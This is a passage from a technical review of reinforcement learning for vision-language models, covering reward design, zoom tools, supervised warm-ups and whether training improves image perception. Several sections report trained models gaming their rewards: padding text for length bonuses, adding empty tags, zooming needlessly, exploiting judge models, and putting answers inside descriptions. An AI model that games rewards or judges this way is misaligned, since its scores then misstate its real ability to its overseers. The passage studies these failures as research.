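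In *ASTER*, a warm-up of fine-tuning on rollouts with many tool calls lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.0%. Warming up on two datasets from other groups, in which most rollouts had only one or two tool calls, worked no better than skipping the warm-up. When Zhang, He and colleagues divided their own 45,000 rollouts by length, the 4,000 with at least nine tool calls gave the best results, beating the full set.

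So how a model succeeds seems to matter as well as how often. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns rewards most easily. For a strong reasoner, that may be thinking without tools, and for a weak searcher, it may be guessing. A warm-up can get the model to use a more demanding method often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. This fits the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, in which solutions with useful habits prepared a model for reinforcement learning even when their final answers were wrong.

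It is still unclear why training fails on long web searches without supervised examples, because InfoAgent's questions were matched to the ability of the warmed-up model. A fairer test would start the original Qwen3-14B on questions that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time, then make them gradually harder. If it learned to search for dozens of steps, the 14,000 rollouts from o3 would have been useful but not necessary. If it mastered the easy questions but got no further, the case that it lacks the necessary skills would be much stronger.

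## Training vision-language models on checkable answers about images

Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's release, researchers were applying its training method to these models. Like a logic puzzle, a question about an image usually comes with the facts needed to answer it, but the model has to extract them from the image. It can misread the image, or read it correctly and reason badly, and a reward for the final answer does not distinguish between these errors.

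### How the model reads an image

A vision-language model has three main parts. The vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch. A connector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the language model's text tokens. The language model takes the image tokens and the question as one sequence and generates its response one token at a time.

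Several groups used Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, in which each image token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 40 × 30, or 1,200, tokens, and a road sign 20 pixels wide may share one token with its background. Developers also cap the number of tokens per image, so the program shrinks very large pictures, which makes small objects even harder to recognise.

In reinforcement learning, the image tokens are part of the prompt, not the model's output, so they get no advantage, and the update changes only the probabilities of the generated text. But those probabilities depend on every part of the network, so the update can also change the vision encoder. Some trainers freeze the encoder to prevent this. Others use LoRA, which freezes all the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

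The term "base" is less clear for vision-language models than for text-only ones. Developers usually join an existing vision encoder to an existing language model and then train the combination on images with text. A base vision-language model has had this training but no supervised fine-tuning. But the language model inside it may already have had such fine-tuning. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, contains a language model that began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so even its "pretrained" version is not a pure base model. Alibaba released pretrained versions of Qwen2-VL but only instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL. When Qwen2.5-VL is called the "base model" in a paper, the term means only that training started from it.

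### Rewards that a program can compute

Many questions about images have short answers that a program can check. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, used four such checks in one training run:

| Task | What the program compares | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Option letters | 0 or 1 |
| Counting objects | Digits | 0 or 1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematical expressions | 0 or 1 |
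| Locating an object | Predicted and true boxes | Any value from 0 to 1 |

Multiple-choice answers are easy to check but also easy to guess. If a model guesses between two options, 99% of groups of 8 rollouts will contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO will reinforce the lucky guesses. This luck averages out over many questions, but it makes the learning signal noisier.

Exact matching is too strict for distances and sizes. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between the predicted and true values by the smaller of the two. If a table is 2 metres long, estimates of 2.5 metres and 1.6 metres both have an error of 0.25, because each is wrong by a factor of 1.25. Dividing by the true length would give the underestimate an error of only 0.20.

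For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box runs from 100 to 300 pixels across the image and from 100 to 200 pixels down, while the predicted box runs from 150 to 350 across and from 120 to 220 down. Each has an area of 200 × 100 = 20,000. They overlap from 150 to 300 across and from 120 to 200 down, an area of 150 × 80 = 12,000. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 12,000 = 28,000, so

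IoU = 12,000 / 28,000 ≈ 0.43

A model can't easily inflate this score by drawing a huge box. A box around the whole of a 1,000 by 800 image would contain the object but score only 20,000/800,000, or 0.025. IoU has drawbacks as a reward. It is 0 for any two boxes that don't overlap, so a near miss gets the same reward as a box far from the object. The same error also lowers IoU more for small objects. A sideways error of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90 for a box 200 pixels wide but 0.33 for one 20 pixels wide.

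To find out which checks helped, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B several times, leaving out one check each time. With all four checks, its average accuracy on three benchmarks of visual mathematics rose from 25.3% to 29.1%. Without multiple choice, it fell to 24.6%, below the score before training. Most of that drop came from WeMath, a multiple-choice benchmark, so it may reflect a lack of practice with the format more than with the mathematics. Leaving out the box reward made almost no difference (29.4%), which suggests that learning to locate objects did not help with mathematics.

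### VisualThinker-R1-Zero

VisualThinker-R1-Zero, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, is the clearest early example of zero-RL on images. They started from the pretrained version of Qwen2-VL-2B, so the run is zero-RL in the strict sense. They trained it only on the static questions from SAT, a dataset of 218,000 questions about scenes generated by a physics engine. The static questions concern the relative positions, depth and number of objects.

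A response earned 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for the correct tags. The prompt ended with an opening reasoning tag, so the model's response began inside the reasoning section. Training used GRPO with groups of 8 responses, each limited to 700 tokens, and ran for 1,500 steps on four GPUs. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the same pretrained model on SAT.

They tested the models on CV-Bench, which has 2,638 questions based on standard vision datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

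| Model | Counting | Position | Depth | Distance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.7 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| The same, fine-tuned on SAT | 60.0 | 68.9 | 55.0 | 45.8 | 57.8 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 59.6 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct | 45.4 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 |

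Much of the 28-point gain over the pretrained model came from learning to answer at all. The depth questions ask which of two objects is closer, so guessing would score about 50%. The pretrained model scored 0.2%, so it almost never gave a usable answer, and the team reports that it tended to write HTML code. After training, its accuracy on depth was 54.2%, little better than guessing.

The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison. Reinforcement learning beat it by 1.6 points overall, entirely because of the distance questions. On VSR, where the model must judge whether a statement about the position of objects is true, reinforcement learning scored 62.3% and the fine-tuned model 35.8%. But guessing would score about 50% there too, so the fine-tuned model probably gave many unusable answers. On the spatial questions in BLINK, another benchmark, the two were almost equal, at 53.2% and 52.4%.

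Zhou and colleagues were at least as interested in how the model reasoned. Its responses became shorter early in training as it stopped writing HTML, then grew longer as its accuracy rose. In one response it wrote that a bed was not above a doorway, then added "But wait! I can think of something else" and began to reconsider. The team presents this as the first successful replication of DeepSeek's "aha moment" in a model that reads images. The growth in length is weaker evidence than it seems, because their version of GRPO keeps the division by length that favours long wrong answers.

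When the instruction-tuned model was given the same training, its responses shrank early on and stayed short. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each, then answered "box" without measuring anything. Zhou and colleagues call this trivial reasoning. They suspected that the vision encoder was learning instead of the language model, so they tried freezing the encoder in one run and the language model in another. Both runs were more accurate than a run that trained the whole model, but the reasoning remained trivial.

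Another experiment added a reward of 0.001 per token to encourage longer responses. An extra 500 tokens therefore added 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The model repeated obvious statements about a giraffe and a person until it reached the length limit, and accuracy did not improve.

The instruction-tuned model scored 6.5 points higher than VisualThinker-R1-Zero, even though its reasoning was trivial. Long reasoning may not help much with questions that a person would answer at a glance.

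### Distances and sizes in video

Liao and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, found more support for this in April 2025. They used VSI-bench, a set of questions about rooms shown in videos, such as how many chairs there are, how far apart two objects are, or how large the room is. Before any further training, asking Qwen2-VL to think step by step made its answers longer and less accurate.

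The researchers built a training dataset called VSI-100k from ScanNet, a collection of indoor 3D scans in which people labelled the objects. A program can calculate the answers from the scans, so no one had to write them. About 75,000 of the more than 100,000 questions ask for the distance between two objects. The rest cover counts, sizes of objects and rooms, and relative distance and direction. The researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions so the model had to name an object instead of matching a letter. They left out two of the benchmark's topics, route planning and the order in which objects appear, to test whether learning would carry over to them.

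They trained Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters using GRPO and LoRA, with 14 sampled answers per question. The paper describes the smaller model as pretrained, but it was probably the instruction-tuned version, so its results are weak evidence about strict zero-RL. It could already follow an instruction to reason in numbered steps, whereas the pretrained model in the previous experiment often wrote HTML.

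| Training | 2B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.6 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 29.6 | – |
| GRPO, observations first | 31.2 | – |
| GRPO, short answer only | 35.4 | 40.7 |

The best small model wrote no reasoning and scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (34.0). Its largest gains were on questions with numerical answers, such as counting, where accuracy rose from 21.4 to 53.6. On relative direction, which takes more steps to work out, it reached only 30.9, while the versions that wrote reasoning or observations before answering reached 38.5 and 41.8. Reasoning seems to help on some questions more than others, but the average score doesn't show this because most of the gains were on questions that need little reasoning.

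Little of the improvement carried over to the two topics left out of training. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on route planning from 27.8 to 34.0, but supervised fine-tuning raised it to 33.0, and neither method raised the score on order of appearance by a full point.

Liao and colleagues also had trouble with their rewards. Some rollouts in the observation format left out the observations but still had correct tags. When the team added a reward for length, the model began adding extra tags with no meaningful content. Training collapsed without a KL penalty but stayed stable with a penalty weight of 0.0001. In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) instead dropped the penalty for an InternVL model because a weight of 0.01 made responses shorter and reduced the reward. Both results could be right, since this weight is a hundred times larger.

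### Does a supervised warm-up help?

Mathematics problems with diagrams need longer reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a model learning to solve them should imitate worked solutions before it starts reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues argue that imitation limits what reinforcement learning can later achieve, while Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, argue that reinforcement learning alone is not enough.

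Both groups made their worked solutions in much the same way. A vision-language model described each image in words, and DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images, wrote a solution from the description. Both groups then kept the solutions with correct final answers.

Chen and colleagues ended up with about 126,000 solutions for fine-tuning and 25,000 separate questions for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B on 25,000 of the solutions and then applied GRPO. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200,000 solutions and then applied GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. They called their run without this fine-tuning Vision-R1-Zero, but it almost certainly started from an instruction-tuned model, since Alibaba released no other kind of Qwen2.5-VL.

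The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first two columns cover six benchmarks and the last covers three, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B pretrained | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8 | 49.6 |
| Warm-up only | – | – | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 30.7 | 32.5 | 50.7 |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 19.8 | 47.7 |
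| Reinforcement learning only, with length limits | – | – | 51.8 |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning with length limits | – | – | 55.4 |

The two sets of results mostly agree. In all three models, a warm-up followed by ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Both groups also found that the warm-up alone lowered accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 31.8% to 21.6% after fine-tuning on 25,000 solutions, and to 12.7% after fine-tuning on the full set.

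The difference comes from the length limits, which only Huang and colleagues tried. After the warm-up, their model wrote very long solutions, but its correct ones were mostly short. When they allowed 16,000 tokens per response during reinforcement learning, the model kept writing long solutions without becoming more accurate. They then limited responses to 4,000 tokens in a first stage and 8,000 in a second, which raised the average from 47.7% to 55.4%. Keeping the limit at 4,000 throughout gave 54.3%, so most of the gain came from the initial limit.

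The warm-up added 3.6 points over direct reinforcement learning under the same limits, which is the fairest comparison. Most of the gain came from MM-Math, where accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.2%. This is a useful improvement on hard problems, but it required 200,000 solutions from a much stronger reasoning model.

Chen and colleagues go too far when they call supervised fine-tuning incompatible with GRPO for this kind of reasoning, because they tested only one family of solutions and did not test length limits. Their choice of examples may also have made the results worse. They picked the 25,000 solutions that were least predictable to two Qwen models, hoping that a model would learn more from hard examples. Training on such text moves a model further from the kind of text it already produces. The selection can't be the whole explanation, since training on the full set did even more damage.

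Their reward curves for Qwen2.5-VL-3B show that a warm-up can raise the early reward but lower the final one. After fine-tuning on 10,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the model started reinforcement learning with a reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 without a warm-up. But it finished at about 0.35, while the model without a warm-up reached 0.5. Warm-ups often helped in the search experiments, where the example rollouts came from models that were using a search engine. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, never saw the images it was reasoning about, so a model imitating it could learn to write about diagrams without learning to read them.

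Fine-tuning on examples without any reasoning works even worse for visual mathematics. When Huang and colleagues removed the reasoning from their examples and fine-tuned on only the questions and answers, accuracy after reinforcement learning was only 39.8%. But similar fine-tuning on short answers worked fairly well for the spatial questions in SAT and VSI-100k, perhaps because those questions need few intermediate steps.

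### Model size and difficulty

*MM-Eureka* compares starting models more directly. Meng and colleagues trained three InternVL2.5 models without a warm-up: the instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and the pretrained models with 8 billion and 38 billion. They used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/7, or +0.86, and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/7, or −0.29.

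| Starting model | Training questions | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B instruction-tuned | 54,000 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| 8B pretrained | 9,300 | – | Training unstable |
| 38B pretrained | 9,300 | 40.0 | 44.7 |

The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks. The 38-billion-parameter model averaged slightly more than its counterpart instruction-tuned on 16.3 million examples, which averaged 43.9. It scored much higher on school problems (46.4 against 37.2) and olympiad problems (37.3 against 29.3). It was well behind on MathVista (64.2 against 71.9), which includes more general questions about figures, so reinforcement learning on mathematics did not replace what the other model had gained from its broader training.

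Meng and colleagues conclude that small models struggle to train stably in this setting. But VisualThinker-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model with only 2 billion parameters and still learned, and Chen and colleagues trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included mathematics. Size probably matters because it affects how often a model answers correctly. A small model will often guess right when asked which of two objects is closer, but will rarely solve a school geometry problem with a free-form answer.

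The choice of questions may also have put the small pretrained model at a disadvantage. The team had the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model try each question eight times and removed those it always or never solved. Without this filter, even the instruction-tuned model's training was unstable. The remaining questions suited that model but may have been too hard for the pretrained one, much as InfoAgent's questions suited only the model that had been through a warm-up. Training the pretrained model on easier questions would better test whether its size was the obstacle.

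### Learning to zoom

Meng and colleagues describe a "visual aha moment", in which their model writes "Upon closer inspection" and revises its reading of the image. The model may attend to different image tokens, but it receives no new ones. If shrinking the image beforehand removed a detail, the model can't recover it by rereading.

A zoom tool can recover detail that is lost when an image is shrunk. Suppose the program shrinks an image from 5,600 pixels wide to 1,400. A region that was 280 pixels square is now 70 pixels square and takes up about 6 tokens. If the program instead cuts that region from the original image, it takes up 100 tokens. OpenAI's o3 could already crop and zoom while reasoning, but OpenAI had not explained how o3 learned to do this.

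In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a model to zoom in on parts of an image without showing it any example rollouts. This works like the search loop, except that the model writes the coordinates of a box instead of a query. A program crops that region and adds it to the sequence as new image tokens. Loss masking excludes these tokens from the update. The model can zoom up to six times before it answers.

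DeepEyes is not zero-RL because it started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Alibaba released only in an instruction-tuned version. That model could already locate objects, with about 89% accuracy on a standard test, so it needed to learn when and where to zoom, but not how to write box coordinates.

Even so, the model rarely zoomed at first and often chose the wrong region. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that it always or never answered correctly. Among the questions about fine detail, they kept only those that it could answer when given the right region. They also added a bonus for zooming at least once, but only if the final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent on V\*, which tests small details in large images, and on two versions of HR-Bench, which use 4K and 8K images.

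| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without zooming | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zooming allowed, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus only with a correct answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the conditional bonus, it zoomed more and more often for about the first 20 steps but chose its regions badly. From step 20 to step 45, it zoomed frequently and the IoU between its boxes and the true regions improved. By the end, at step 80, it zoomed less often but still accurately.

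The reported 18.9-point gain on V\* is weaker evidence for zooming than it appears, because training without zooming gained 17.3 points. The 1.6-point difference is about three of the test's 191 questions. Zooming made no difference at 4K resolution, but at 8K it raised accuracy by nearly 12 points over training without it.

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the trained DeepEyes model with and without the tool and found that even the benefit at 8K mostly disappeared. The model zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but having the tool raised its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K by only 1.4 points and lowered it on V\*. This is compatible with the earlier result if seeing cropped regions during training taught the model to read whole images better. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the DeepEyes training, accuracy on V\*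 without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

The bonus encourages the model to zoom when it doesn't need to. If it can already answer a question from the whole image, a pointless zoom followed by the right answer still earns more than the right answer alone. The model that *ASTER* rewarded for using code ended up running trivial checks for the same reason. And as DeepEyes improves, it can answer more of its training questions without zooming.

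Zhao and colleagues periodically updated the set of training questions. They tested the current model on each question twice, once with only the whole image and once with the correct region added, and kept the question only if the region raised accuracy enough. For example, if the model's accuracy on a question is 40% without the region and 90% with it, the model can benefit from learning to zoom. If accuracy without the region later rises to 88%, the model has little more to learn about zooming from that question. On easy questions, they reversed the incentive and rewarded correct answers that did not use the zoom tool.

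This method raised the accuracy of the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.5% to 90.1% on V\* and from 67.9% to 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K. Its final V\* score equals the one reported for DeepEyes, but the untrained model scored seven points higher here than in the DeepEyes experiments, so the method's advantage on that benchmark is unclear. A better argument for the method is that its model relies more on the content of zoomed-in crops, whereas DeepEyes usually reported an object as present even in a crop that did not contain it.

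## Whether visual training improves perception or only answering

If only the final answer is rewarded, a lucky guess earns as much as a correct reading of the image. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct reasoned about a right triangle OAE that does not exist in the diagram, yet guessed the right answer. After reinforcement learning on answers alone, the model referred to a line RG, which does not exist either, and got the problem right again, so the reward had reinforced the misreading along with the answer.

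Training can raise a model's accuracy without improving how well it reads diagrams. Suppose a model reads the diagram correctly in half of its rollouts and always reasons correctly when it does. In the other half, it misreads the diagram and picks one of four options at random, so it is right 25% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%, and a fifth of the rewarded rollouts contain a misreading. Now suppose that C is the right option in 40% of the training questions. If the model learns to choose C whenever it would otherwise guess, it is right in 40% of the rollouts with a misreading, and its overall accuracy rises to 70%.

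On real benchmarks, too, models can score well above chance from the text alone. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. It scored 46.5% with the images and 39.4% without them, while random guessing would score 26.0%. About two thirds of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the text and the answer options. On BLINK, the share was only about a quarter.

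### Training without images

Removing the images from a test shows whether a model uses them. To find out whether it learned from its training images, researchers can remove those instead and test it with normal ones. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, with four kinds of input. They used GRPO for 100 steps, froze the vision encoder and ran each version three times. Before training, the model scored 17.5% with real test images and 9.0% with blank grey ones. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

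| Supplied with each training question | Gain with real test images | Gain with grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| No image | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Training on grey images produced about half the gain of training on real ones, and 78% of the gain with the 7-billion-parameter model. The improved models still needed images at test time. They had become better at answering geometry questions when given the diagram, but much of that improvement did not depend on having diagrams during training. Learning to state an answer clearly does not explain the gain from grey images, since grey-image training produced almost the same share of the full gain on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

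Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found a similar effect in physics. They made four versions of each of 1,000 problems, moving the information step by step from the text into the image. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on about 8,000 other problems that GPT-5-mini had selected because they needed their images. They did one training run with the normal images and another with all-black images.

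| Training | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, all in the image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Normal images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

Training on black images worked slightly better than training on normal ones. The gap between the text and image versions widened partly because both scores roughly doubled. Accuracy on the image version was 65% of accuracy on the text version before training, 59% after normal training, and 62% after training on black images. Still, if training had mainly improved perception, the image version should have gained the most.

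These gains must come from the text. The model trained without images still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse after Xiang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the training text, but it gained almost nothing after they deleted all of it. Some of what the model learns from text is a shortcut, such as exploiting the answer options, but some is useful practice in choosing equations and calculating. A gain from training without images may therefore be real, but it isn't evidence of better perception.

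*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that leading trained models score as well or better when the test images are removed. This conflicts with the large drop on Geometry3K, possibly because only some benchmarks can be answered largely from their text.

### Counting the misreadings

Researchers have also sorted wrong answers by their cause. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO training on ViRL39K, a mixed set of about 39,000 questions. They attributed 67% to mistakes in perception, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. Xiao and colleagues attributed 68% to 78% of errors to perception in smaller samples from two 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models trained on Geometry3K.

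These shares show that perception is a bottleneck, but training may still have improved it. Suppose a model makes 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors, and training removes 10 perception errors and 30 reasoning errors. Perception errors fall to 40 but now make up two thirds of the total.

Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on the same 50 problems before and after training. A change in perception can show up only on problems where a model read the image correctly either before or after training, but not both. Each model had six such problems, split 5 to 1 for Qwen2-VL and 4 to 2 for Qwen2.5-VL. If training had no effect, splits at least this uneven would occur 22% and 69% of the time, respectively. Xiao and colleagues conclude that rewarding answers alone does not effectively improve perception. But with six such problems, only a 6–0 split would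 have been statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

Fixing a misreading does not always fix the answer either. Wang and colleagues checked how a model trained with their own method, described below, handled 60 problems that had caused perception errors. It got 41% right, misread 24% again, and made a different kind of mistake on 25%.

### Longer reasoning and longer training

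A model may use the image less as its solution gets longer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight scored lower on a group of five perception benchmarks. They also gave less attention to the image tokens. Attention is the weight a model puts on each earlier token when it computes the next one. As the reasoning grew longer, attention to the image fell further and attention to the instructions rose. Length alone can't explain why the instructions received more attention, because a longer text leaves less for any one part of it.

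Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the length of the model's reasoning by shifting its internal activations towards those typical of long or short solutions. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. Mathematics tasks benefited from longer reasoning than perception tasks did, but removing the reasoning altogether hurt performance on both. This suggests that some reasoning helps a model use an image, but too much hinders it.

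Models trained by reinforcement learning alone did better on perception than models with a supervised warm-up, which adds a little to the case against warm-ups in visual mathematics. But the models came from different groups and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show that the warm-up caused the difference.

A model's perception can get worse during training even while its benchmark score improves. Ye and colleagues measured this with pairs of plots that share a question but differ in one fact, such as the position of a named point. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both plots, so one that ignores the image and gives the same answer twice gets none. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on real images for 400 steps without freezing the vision encoder. In two runs, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy on the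 pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. Pair accuracy had barely changed in the 100-step runs with a frozen encoder. The two experiments also used differently filtered questions, so it is unclear whether the longer training, the unfrozen encoder or the different questions caused the loss.

### Rewarding the model for depending on the image

One proposed repair penalises a model whose output would be nearly the same without the image. Wang and colleagues call their version PAPO. It works as follows:

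1. The model answers a question with the full image.
2. A program blacks out about 60% of the image, in small patches chosen at random.
3. The trainer calculates how probable the same response would be with the masked image.
4. It divides the probability with the full image by the probability with the masked one to get x, and adds x − log x − 1 to the objective with a small weight.

The formula is the same as GRPO's KL penalty, but here training is meant to increase the term. If masking the image doesn't change the response's probability, x is 1 and the term is 0. If the full image makes the response twice as likely, x is 2 and the term is about 0.31.

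The method needs no extra labels, but it processes each response a second time. A training step took 19% longer for the 3-billion-parameter model and 42% longer for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training began directly with reinforcement learning, although the Qwen2.5-VL starting models had already been through instruction tuning. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9% for the smaller model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the larger one. In the sample of errors Wang and colleagues classified, perception errors fell by 30.5%.

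PAPO's largest reported gain in average accuracy over all the benchmarks, 17.5% in relative terms, is misleading because it compares PAPO with a run of another algorithm, DAPO, that collapsed during training. A stabilised run of DAPO scored 62.3%, against 63.2% for PAPO. Much of PAPO's apparent benefit also comes from removing the ordinary KL penalty. Without that penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.3% with GRPO and 61.5% with PAPO, though the smaller model still gained three points from PAPO.

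The masking term has no upper limit, so a model can exploit it by writing text whose probability changes sharply when the image is masked. When the term was weighted too heavily, the models began to produce irrelevant words and numbers, and the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%. Masking the whole image caused this collapse sooner. Wang and colleagues prevented it in the larger model by also penalising high entropy, both with the image masked and with it unmasked. The term still measures only how much the response depends on the image, and a confident misreading can depend on the image as much as an accurate description does.

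*Thinking with Deltas* adds a second comparison, with an image that is altered but not masked. The model should respond differently when the evidence is missing but similarly when the image is only disturbed. This reduces the reward for reacting to arbitrary changes in the image.

### Rewarding a useful description

Another approach makes the model describe the image before it reasons. *Visionary-R1* (2025) rewards the description if a separate language model can answer the question from it. *Seeing with You* (2026) describes a related method, CapRL, which scores captions by how well a language model without vision can answer questions from them.

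*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to describe an image and to test the description. The model first sees the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then answers again from the question and its own description, without the image. The trainer calculates separate advantages for the two attempts, so a good description can earn a reward even if the first answer was wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5. A separate judge model would have required at least one more GPU or many paid requests.

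A model can game this reward by putting the answer in the description. If it writes "the diagram shows that the answer is C", the second attempt can succeed whether or not C came from the image. A description can also earn a reward when the question can be answered without the image, and the MathVerse results suggest that many questions can. Trainers could reduce this problem by removing questions that the model can answer from the text alone. A more basic limitation is that some visual details, such as the exact shape of a curve, are hard to put into words.

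### Rewarding correct observations

Xiao and colleagues reward the model for stating specific visual facts that it should have noticed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Geometry3K training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and had another language model extract visual facts, such as "GE = 10", from them. This left 1,442 problems. In a manual check, 96% of the extracted facts were accurate. During training, a judge model compares each response with the facts extracted for that problem. If the response correctly states three of four facts, the perception reward is 0.75, which the trainer adds to the rewards for the answer and format.

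The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks for models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 50.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for repetition | 51.7% |
| The same, with the perception reward | 53.0% |

The perception reward itself added about 1.4 points. The repetition penalty was necessary because models trained with the perception reward began to repeat themselves. On the 50 problems used earlier, the new model and the original differed in how they read the image on 12, split 10 to 2. This difference is barely statistically significant, comes from very few problems, and does not directly compare the new model with one trained by ordinary GRPO.

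This method takes more preparation than the other two because a strong model must solve the problems first. It also needs a capable judge throughout training. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off, but the trained model scored lower on MathVerse than the untrained one (46.1% against 47.4%). The model had apparently learned to produce answers that the judge scored highly. The formula also counts only the listed facts, so it doesn't directly penalize the model for inventing others.

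Two later proposals try to locate errors more precisely. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) has the model put observations and reasoning in separate tagged blocks, so a trainer can reward the observations directly. It relies on an instruction-tuned model to follow this format, which a strict base model might not do. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to evaluate intermediate observations.

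### When training does improve perception

Rewarding only the answer can improve perception if the model has to read the image correctly to get the reward. Ye and colleagues showed this with generated plots of labelled points. In one example, the model must give the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and (6, −1) in a paired plot, so the same question has a different answer for each. The model has to find the right point before it can read the value. Without the images, the untrained model's success rate on the training questions was only 0.3%.

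Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on 2,880 such questions, about plots with 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Four runs trained on grey images gained essentially nothing when tested on real images after 30 steps. Another experiment kept the training images but added captions from which the model could work out the answers. The gain after 30 steps was 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without captions, even though the model earned almost the same reward.

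The vision encoder was frozen, so the model received the same image tokens before and after training. It had learned to use the information in them better. The skill carried over to a separate set of plots in which the question names the point, raising accuracy on pairs from 76.8% to 94.8%. It carried over much less to tables and other kinds of plot, where scores changed by at most 5.3 points. It is still unknown whether this would work on photographs.

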